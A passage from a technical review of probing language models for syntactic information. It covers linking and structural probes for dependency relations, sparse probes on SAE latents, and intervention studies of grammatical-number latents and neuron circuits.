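If the probe accepts both correct pairs, the left side is greater than $2\tau$. If it rejects both crossed pairs, the right side is at most $2\tau$. The two sides are equal, so the probe cannot do both, and it gets at most three of the four pairs right.

The proof makes no assumption about the activations, so a better model or layer does not help. Neither does a larger $k$. Replacing the activations with SAE latents does not help either, because the encoder processes each word separately and the score is still a sum of one term per word.

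The same problem arises if the probe chooses the highest-scoring head for each word instead of using a threshold. The dependent's term is the same for every candidate head, so it can't change how the heads rank. The probe therefore picks the same head for every word in the sentence, except for that head itself, since a word can't be its own head.

A probe that adds a separate score for each word may still do well on a test that uses random word pairs. Most of these pairs, such as "dogs" and "and", are implausible from their word classes alone, and an additive score can reject many of them. Only crossed pairs, which match a subject with another subject's verb, test whether the probe can identify which subject belongs to which verb.

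To find links, the score has to include a product of the two activations:

$$s(i, j) = h_i^{\top} A\, h_j$$

Suppose one latent has an activation of 1 on every word of the first clause and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for the second clause. Multiplying each latent's activation at "dogs" by its activation at "bark" and adding the two products gives 1. The same calculation for "dogs" and "sleep" gives 0. Two pairs of latents are enough to separate all four cases, although each latent is useless on its own.

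In a sparse linking probe, $k$ would therefore limit the number of non-zero entries in $A$, each of which pairs a latent at one word with a latent at the other. With 131,072 latents, there are about 17 billion possible entries. Specifying 16 of them takes about 500 bits, compared with 228 for 16 single latents, so choosing entries allows many more chance matches than choosing single latents.

The natural measure of size for a dense linking probe is the rank of $A$. A matrix of rank $r$ can be written as $A = U^{\top}V$, where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ rows each. The score is then a sum of $r$ products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of all the coordinates at one word by a weighted sum of all the coordinates at the other.

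### The structural probe and its rank

The best-known linking probe uses a distance. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix $B$ that maps activations into a space where words close together in the dependency tree are also close together geometrically:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 = \lVert Bh_i\rVert^2 + \lVert Bh_j\rVert^2 - 2\,(Bh_i)\cdot(Bh_j)$$

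The first two terms on the right each depend on one word, but the last is a product of both, so the proof above does not apply.

They trained $B$ to make the squared distance between any two words match the number of links on the path between them in the tree. At test time, the predicted tree is the one that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of true links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring their direction and relation.

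A probe on the best layer of BERT-large recovered 82.5% of the links in the Penn Treebank test set, and one on ELMo's first layer recovered 77.0%. Joining each word to its neighbor recovered 48.9%, and a probe on an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors recovered 59.8%. The trained layers clearly improve on both baselines, but a score of 50% would mean very little because it would barely beat joining neighbors.

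Hewitt and Manning then limited the rank of $B$ by limiting its number of rows. Accuracy stopped improving at a rank of about 64 or 128 in all three models they tested, although the activations have 768 or 1,024 dimensions. So the information this probe uses fits in a fairly small subspace.

This doesn't mean that 64 neurons or 64 latents would do. Each row of $B$ can put weight on every coordinate, and the necessary rank, unlike the necessary number of coordinates, stays the same when the axes rotate. The rank does give a lower limit. A structural probe that reads only $k$ coordinates has a rank of at most $k$, so it cannot beat the best probe of rank $k$ on the same activations. (The limit doesn't carry over to SAE latents, which are nonlinear functions of the activation.)

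Nor does the rank count the kinds of relation that a model represents. Consider three words in a chain, $a$–$b$–$c$, whose squared distances match the tree exactly. Then

$$2 = \lVert B(h_a - h_c)\rVert^2 = 1 + 1 + 2\,B(h_a - h_b)\cdot B(h_b - h_c)$$

so the last product is zero and the two links are perpendicular. A similar calculation shows that every link in a tree must be perpendicular to every other. An exact copy of a 40-word sentence's tree therefore needs 39 dimensions, even if all the links have the same relation. Real probes only approximate the distances and may manage with fewer dimensions, but sentence length probably affects the rank at which accuracy levels off.

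Training never shows $B$ the names of the relations. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, nevertheless found traces of them. They trained structural probes in 11 languages and recovered 76.8% of links on average, compared with 52.9% when the model's layers were untrained. Accuracy again levelled off at a rank of about 64 or 128. They then computed a difference vector for each true link:

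$$v = B(h_{head} - h_{dep})$$

In a two-dimensional plot, these vectors formed clusters that largely matched the relations in Universal Dependencies, and English and French examples of the same relation often fell in the same cluster. Training pushes the length of each vector towards 1, so relations must differ mainly in the direction of their vectors.

Chi and colleagues started from pairs of words that they knew were linked, so these clusters are evidence about labelling links, not finding them. A linear classifier on the difference vector is a special case of the labelling probe above, in which the weights for one word are the negatives of the weights for the other. The plots suggest that a dense labelling probe could do well, but they don't show how many neurons or latents a probe would need.

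### Which links are easy to recover?

An average score over all links hides large differences between relations. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (August 2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues trained rank-64 structural probes on five models and scored each of 42 relations separately. They used the Penn Treebank with Stanford labels, which predate the Universal Dependencies labels.

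| Model | Text available at each word | Links recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Whole sentence | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Whole sentence | 78.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | Whole sentence | 76.2% |
| GPT-2-base | Preceding text | 77.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | Preceding text | 78.3% |

The two left-to-right models did about as well as the others. That makes sense for a linking probe, which reads the later word of each pair as well as the earlier one. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, barely beat the much smaller GPT-2, though the fixed rank might have limited its score.

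The easiest relations mostly involve small sets of words in fixed patterns, such as the auxiliary in a passive ("was sent"). The hardest relations connect clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Frequency does not explain this difference, since passive auxiliaries are among the easiest relations and adverbial clauses among the hardest, even though they are about equally common in the development data.

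Distance matters much more. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of separation and then levelled off. Of passive auxiliaries, 90% are within two words of their head, while the same share of adverbial clauses are within 17 words. But the pattern varies between relations, and accuracy hardly changed with distance for clauses that serve as the object of a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies".

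A relation also tends to be harder if its heads are very different words. To measure this, Vigneaux and colleagues used an entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\, p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's heads that are the word $x$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity between the vectors of words $x$ and $y$, with negative values set to zero. Two equally common heads give 1 bit if their similarity is 0, 0.42 bits if it is 0.5, and 0 bits if it is 1.

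For BERT-base, the fitted accuracy on a relation was

$$1.045 - 0.082\,H - 0.252\,m + 0.163\,s$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of distance. If the logarithms are natural, as in the paper's other distance model, doubling every distance lowers the fitted accuracy by about 17 points. An extra bit of head entropy lowers it by about 8. The three quantities accounted for 74% of the weighted variation between relations in BERT-base, and between 61% and 75% in the other models. The variety of dependents had no comparable effect.

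As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a model trained on sentences with shuffled words. The probe recovered only 9.3% of links, and the effect of distance disappeared, so the pattern does not come from the treebank or the scoring method alone.

They attribute the effect of head variety to a limit on how abstractly models represent syntax, but it could also come from the probe, which has to fit every relation with one rank-64 map. They trained only one probe per layer and did not measure how much the results vary between training runs. Some of the high scores are also easy to reach. In multiword expressions, at least 90% of the links join adjacent words, so linking each word to its neighbor would recover most of them.

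These results suggest caution in using sparse probes to compare relations. If a probe needs more units for adverbial clauses than for determiners, the cause may be the longer distance between head and dependent or the greater variety of heads, rather than a more scattered representation of the relation.

### Latents for a word in a role

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, August 2026) contains the closest test of SAE latents on this kind of information. Zhang and McCoy tested latents against pairings of a syntactic position and a word, such as "actor" as subject. All the sentences followed one template, as in "the actor will see the chef". The 77 occupations and 5 verbs gave 29,645 sentences and 159 pairings.

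The probes took a single vector for the whole sentence as input. For three language models, this vector was the final-layer activation at the period. For three embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search, it was the model's output.

Their theory of these vectors deals with the same difficulty as the crossed pairs. If a vector were only the sum of separate directions for "actor", "chef", "subject" and "object", swapping the two nouns would leave it unchanged. They propose instead that models approximate a tensor product representation, which multiplies each word's vector $f_i$ by the vector $r_i$ of its role before adding:

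$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}\Big) + b$$

The operation $\mathrm{vec}$ writes the matrix as one long list. Since $h$ already contains the product, a linear probe on $h$ alone can identify which word is the subject. The proof about joined activations doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the probe itself has to combine two separate vectors.

Zhang and McCoy assigned each latent of an ordinary TopK SAE to the pairing it matched best on training data, then measured its AUC for that pairing on test sentences. The average AUC was 0.73 to 0.93 for the embedding models and 0.94 to 0.98 for the language models. Part of that difference may come from tuning, because they chose the language models' SAEs by this same score on validation data. SAEs trained with the pairings as labels averaged at least 0.97, but that is little evidence about localization because the labels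 shaped the latents.

Even a $k = 1$ AUC of 0.94 is less impressive than it seems. Each noun is the subject of only about one sentence in 77, and when positives are that rare, a probe can have a high AUC but a low F1.

The average is also taken over latents rather than pairings, so it can be low because many latents match no pairing well, even if every pairing has one excellent latent, or high even if some pairings have none. In ModernBERT, which had the lowest average at 0.73, a dense probe picked the right subject out of 77 in 99.3% of sentences and the right object in 96.5%. The information was clearly available to a linear probe, but these scores don't show the size of the gap at $k = 1$, because the average is an AUC and the dense probe's scores are accuracies.

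Zhang and McCoy also withheld some combinations of noun and position when fitting their formula to the embedding models. The formula still explained about 95% of the variance on sentences with those combinations, compared with 97% on the ordinary test set. This supports the idea that a noun's representation as subject shares structure with its representation as object. An SAE with one latent for each combination of noun and position would obscure this shared structure. It would need 77 latents to cover all the subjects, even if the model marked every subject in the same way.

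### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a k-sparse probe of dependency relations on SAE latents. Zhang and McCoy's sentences all have the same structure, and Bondielli and colleagues studied only parts of speech. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) is about singular and plural rather than dependency relations, but it uses SAEs on the queries and keys of individual attention heads. An attention head multiplies a query at one word by a key at another, which is the kind of product a linking probe needs.

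An experiment could run the same model and SAE as Bondielli and colleagues on GUM, which also has dependency labels. For both naming and labelling, it would train dense probes and sparse probes with 1 to 256 units, using the same baselines as for tags. The labelling test would also need the lookup table of word classes and a probe on each word alone to show whether the second word adds anything.

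Linking would take more care. The test should use crossed pairs from the same sentence, matched as closely as possible for word class and distance. If every word appears equally often in correct and crossed pairs, each latent has exactly the same average activation in both groups. Difference of means would then give every latent a score of zero, including the two clause latents that solve the example. The selection rule has to score pairs of latents instead:

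$$c_{ab} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{linked}[z_a(i)\,z_b(j)] - \mathbb{E}_{crossed}[z_a(i)\,z_b(j)]\,\right|$$

where $z_a(i)$ is the activation of latent $a$ at the dependent and $z_b(j)$ that of latent $b$ at the head. This is feasible despite the 17 billion possible pairs. If 100 latents are active at each word, only 10,000 products are non-zero for any two words, and a program can skip the rest.

The dense baseline would be a product probe on the original activations, with its rank chosen on validation data, because a full matrix for 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million weights and could easily overfit a treebank of 250,000 tokens. A second product probe, trained on the SAE's reconstruction, would show how much of the gap between the sparse and dense probes comes from the SAE. Control tasks for dependency links would need their own selection of latent pairs, just as control tasks for single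 latents need their own selection.

Objects of verbs and objects of prepositions would be a particularly useful pair of Stanford relations to compare. Both are about equally far from their heads, with 90% of each within four words, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that dense probes had similar accuracy on both. But objects of prepositions have heads from a small set of words, while the verbs that head the other relation are more varied. If objects of verbs needed many more pairs of latents, distance would be an unlikely explanation, and the variety of heads a more likely one.

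## Does the model use the latents that a sparse probe selects?

Sparse probes for tags and dependency relations show which latents predict a label, but not whether the model uses those latents. To test that, researchers change the latents and measure how the model's output changes.

Much of this work concerns grammatical number, because English verbs make the result easy to measure. After "The parents near the car", a model should prefer "are" to "is". It is harder to say how a model's output should change if the model stops treating a word as a noun.

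### Copies and companions

When two units are duplicates, a sparse probe gains nothing from using both. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes two such pairs in Pythia-70m. Two latents for plural nouns in the first MLP layer affected later latents in almost the same way, and two latents for plural verbs in the last attention layer were always active together. A probe with $k = 1$ would keep only one latent from a pair and might score as well as one with both. In that case, $k$ understates how many units encode the label.

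One way to look for copies is to delete the selected units from the pool and train a new sparse probe on the rest. If the second probe scores about as well as the first, other units carry the label too. Repeating this until the score drops gives a rough count of the copies.

A probe can also select a latent that only correlates with the label. The same study found that in Pythia-70m, more latents activate on plural nouns than affect the verb, though it doesn't report how many more. The extra latents may still affect other outputs, such as the choice of "they" over "it", so an experiment can show that a latent is unused only for the output it measured.

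### A dense probe's direction has the same weakness

A dense probe also uses whatever helps it predict the label. In the earlier two-unit example, the activation is $h = (y + n,\; n)$, where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, and $n$ is the disturbance. The best probe has weights $w = (1, -1)$, so it gives half its weight to a unit that is unrelated to the label and only helps cancel the disturbance.

To test whether the model uses this direction, a researcher might remove it:

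$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here the edit gives $h' = (n + y/2,\; n + y/2)$. The label is still present in the first coordinate and now also appears in the second, which did not contain it before. If the model's output stays the same, that may be because the edit failed to remove the label.

Removing the difference between the class means, $\delta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, works better. In the example, $\delta = (2, 0)$ and the edited activation is $(0, n)$, which contains no information about the label. In general, this edit makes the two class means equal. Because the logistic loss is convex, a linear probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. When the means are equal, no linear probe can therefore have a lower loss than the best one that ignores the activation. The model may still recover the label from a nonlinear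 pattern, or from unedited layers and positions.

### Changing latents and measuring the effect

Changing a latent requires some care because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. If a researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the model also loses everything that the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original activation:

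$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ is the original list of latents and $z'$ is the edited one. A full test of the latents that a sparse probe selects could go as follows:

1. Select the latents on one set of sentences and keep another set for testing.
2. On the test sentences, record how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form.
3. Set the selected latents to zero, or to their average values, and measure the preference again. Averages are safer because zero may be an unusual value for a latent that is often active.
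4. Give each latent the value it has in a matched sentence, such as "The parent near the car" for "The parents near the car". This keeps the values within their normal range.
5. Remove the dense probe's direction, and separately the difference of class means, at the same tokens.
6. Repeat the edits with random latents that fire about as often, scaled so that the activation changes by the same amount.

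Step 6 can overturn a result. In the study of grammatical number, the researchers trained an SAE on the queries and keys of an attention head that carries number from the subject to the end of the sentence. They removed each of the SAE's 1,024 latents from the query, one at a time. The link between a plural-noun latent and a plural-verb latent weakened by more than half in 11.04% of these edits, but also in 11.62% of edits with random vectors. The researchers then stopped using that kind of SAE.

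Zeroing a single latent can miss its effect when another latent is a copy of it. Suppose the model writes a plural verb whenever $z_1 + z_2 > 0.5$, and both latents are 1 after a plural subject. Setting either latent to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the verb stays plural and each latent appears unused, although the model uses both. Researchers should therefore also zero the selected latents as a group, together with any copies they find.

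The opposite error is to find an effect that the model never normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues, which can be illustrated with two coordinates. Suppose the first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the model ignores it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but the model would write a plural verb if it were 1. If we edit a singular sentence's activation along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ so that its value along that direction matches a plural sentence's, the activation changes from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and the verb becomes plural. The edit works only by activating a coordinate that the model never uses on ordinary text.

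### From probes to latents in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used dense probes to find latents. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. The labels were grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense, from Universal Dependencies treebanks in those 23 languages.

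For each property and language, they trained a logistic probe on the residual stream at layer 16. They summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, so the probe predicted whether the sentence contained, for example, a past tense, but not where. They also trained an SAE on the same layer, with eight latents for each residual dimension.

They then estimated how much each latent influenced the probe's score and kept the top 32 for each property and language. Because the probe is linear and reads the same layer as the SAE, this influence has a simple form. If latent $j$ changes by $\Delta z_j(t)$ at token $t$, the probe's score before conversion to a probability changes by

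$$(w \cdot d_j)\sum_t \Delta z_j(t)$$

No part of the language model runs between the latent and the probe. A latent ranks highly if its direction overlaps with the probe's weights and its activation changes a lot. This is a reasonable way to translate a dense probe into latents, but like the dense probe, it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

Up to half of the top latents for a property were the same across languages. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Brinkmann and colleagues called a latent multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual latents in Llama lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

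These numbers measure an effect on the probes. Brinkmann and colleagues chose the latents for their influence on the probes, so removing them would inevitably hurt the probes. The paper describes no comparison with random latents. It also describes no new probe trained after the removal, so the remaining activation may still have contained the label. The result is better evidence that the probes in different languages rely on the same latents than that the model relies on them.

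A second experiment tested the model itself. The researchers held a single latent at a multiple of its highest observed value while the model translated between English and French, German or Turkish. They ran 64 examples in each setting and used the probes to check whether the grammatical property of the translation had changed. Changing one latent was often enough, for example, to turn a feminine pronoun into a masculine one, and it rarely affected other properties. For some properties, though, the effect of changing one latent was often too weak.

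This shows that a latent shared between languages can control the grammar of the output. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the latent this way, because the researchers picked the latents by hand, tuned the multiple, and often needed values outside the normal range. Some edits produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also observed informally that some latents with a strong effect on a probe did not similarly affect the text the model generated. They suspect that representing a property and using it to generate text are partly separate.

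### Which plural latents affect the verb?

The study of grammatical number started from the model's choice of verb. It used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and trained SAEs on the embeddings and the output of every attention and MLP layer in Pythia-70m.

They first used Cliff's delta to find latents whose activations differed clearly between the two versions. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random plural example has a higher activation than a random singular one, minus the probability of the reverse. This equals $2 \times \mathrm{AUC} - 1$, so their threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an AUC of 0.85. The first filter was therefore much like a sparse probe with $k = 1$.

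The later filters tested for an effect on the verb. Let $B$ be the model's preference for singular verbs, which the researchers averaged over 367 pairs such as "makes" and "make". (With only "is" and "are", they might have picked up latents for tense.) They gave a latent in the plural sentence its value from the singular sentence and computed

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{edited} - B_{plural}}{B_{singular} - B_{plural}}$$

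If $B$ is 2 for the singular sentence, −1 for the plural one and 0.5 after the edit, the strength is 0.5, so changing this latent moves the model's preference halfway to its value for the singular sentence. They also made the reverse edit in the singular sentence. The table gives results for latents in the embedding layer, on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb comes after a relative clause.

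| Model | Latents with a strength of at least 0.2 | Strongest latent, plural to singular | Same latent, singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In these three models, almost all the important latents were active on plural nouns. The researchers conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. A sparse probe for singular nouns would therefore have to give plural latents negative weights. A selection rule that keeps only latents with positive weights could miss the most important latents.

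The strengths of the eight latents in Pythia add up to 3.6, so they cannot be separate shares of a single effect. One likely reason is that their directions overlap, so changing one latent also changes part of what the others represent. The researchers suspect that many of their latents are redundant and that the SAEs split features that should have been one. Finding eight latents is therefore weak evidence that the model contains eight separate pieces of grammatical information.

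Some latents have an effect only in certain sentences. One attention latent in Pythia promotes plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. After a plural subject, the model copies this latent onto every token of a following relative clause. A sparse probe could use it to predict the subject's number from words like "the", where the latent may make the model's choice of verb worse. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", and removing the latent from "mother" made the model more likely to choose a singular verb.

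Raising another latent at the end of sentences with relative clauses strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. In unedited sentences of that kind, however, its value depended on the noun inside the clause instead of the main subject. The researchers concluded that Pythia doesn't use this latent for agreement with the main subject in such sentences. Showing that a model uses a latent therefore requires checking its values on ordinary text as well as the effect of changing it.

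Estimating effects from gradients takes less compute, but it also missed some latents. For one type of sentence, it found only one of three plural latents that had strong effects when the researchers tested them in full. In Gemma and Llama, it missed important latents, so the researchers had to test every latent in the embedding layer.

### Do neurons work as well as latents?

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses latents to describe how a model produces a behaviour. A circuit here is a small set of units and connections that accounts for the behaviour. The candidate units are the latents and the SAE's reconstruction errors. The method uses gradients to estimate each unit's effect on the output, then keeps the units whose effect is above a threshold. It selects connections in the same way.

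*Sparse Feature Circuits* describes three groups of latents in its example of agreement across a relative clause. One detects the subject's number, another detects the start of the phrase that modifies the subject, and a third promotes singular or plural verb forms. A part-of-speech or number probe might find the first group, but its training would not favor the second, which the model also needs.

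Marks and colleagues argued that neurons are too difficult to interpret for many uses of circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits really need more neurons than latents. They used Marks and colleagues' agreement sentences with Llama-3.1-8B and publicly available SAEs, selecting units on 300 sentence pairs and testing on 40. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb form. They replaced units with their average values and computed

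$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{circuit} - m_{none}}{m_{full} - m_{none}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{rest} - m_{none}}{m_{full} - m_{none}}$$

Here $m_{circuit}$ is the preference when only the circuit's units keep their normal values, and $m_{rest}$ is the preference when only the other units do. The full model's preference is $m_{full}$, and $m_{none}$ is the preference when every unit is set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

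Completeness detects the copies that a sparse probe ignores. Suppose the full preference is 4, averaging every unit reduces it to 0, and the circuit alone reaches 3.8. Faithfulness is then 0.95. If copies outside the circuit can still produce a preference of 3, completeness is 0.75, and the circuit has left out much of what the model can use. A k-sparse probe's score resembles faithfulness because it tests whether a few units are enough, but sparse probing has no measure like completeness.

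Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect values on both measures with about 200 neurons, and their neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of latents. One reason they give for why neurons had looked worse before is that earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, after a matrix has mapped the neuron activations back to the residual stream. Circuits made of the neurons themselves, read just after the nonlinearity, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. This fits the earlier argument about preferred axes.

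The other reason was the method for estimating each unit's effect. With the usual method, which averages gradients over several intermediate activations, neurons still did somewhat worse than latents. This difference disappeared with RelP, a method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on the given input. RelP was used only to choose the neurons, and the final tests used the original model.

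The 200 neurons are not comparable to $k$ in a sparse probe, because they come from many layers and the same neuron at two positions counts as two, whereas a probe usually reads one layer at one position. The sentences also follow four simple templates. Still, Arora and colleagues found similar results when they selected neurons without the matched sentences, and in two Gemma models. For subject–verb agreement, at least, small circuit size is no longer a good reason to prefer latents to neurons.

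### Are latents worth a lower probe score?

There is little reason to accept a lower score when the aim is to predict a known label, and Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe on the original activations. They also recommend trying directions in the original activations first when the aim is to change a model's output. They cite a test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was steered to respond in a chosen language. A difference of class means scored 84.5 on the residual stream and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

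Arora and colleagues add that SAEs introduce reconstruction error, feature splitting and feature absorption, and that they have to be trained. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model. Arora and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a new SAE method should have to show that it improves on neurons.

The case for latents depends mostly on what a researcher can learn from them. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that people can look at where a latent fires and judge whether it matches the intended concept. They also argue that changing a neuron often affects unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues removed latents that a person judged irrelevant to a classifier's task, which made the classifier generalize better. The classifier's original score would not have shown this benefit.

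Neurons can also be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to understand easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. A circuit of 200 latents might be easier to read than one of 200 neurons, but their agreement test measured only the size and effect of circuits, not how easy they are to read.

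Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest that an SAE is most worthwhile when researchers can reuse its latents for many questions or discover something they were not looking for. The default singular is a good example from syntax. Reversing the signs of a dense plural-noun probe's weights turns it into a probe for singular nouns, so the weights cannot show which of the two the model marks. The latents suggested that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Repeating that study with neurons instead of latents would be a fair test of how much the SAE contributed.
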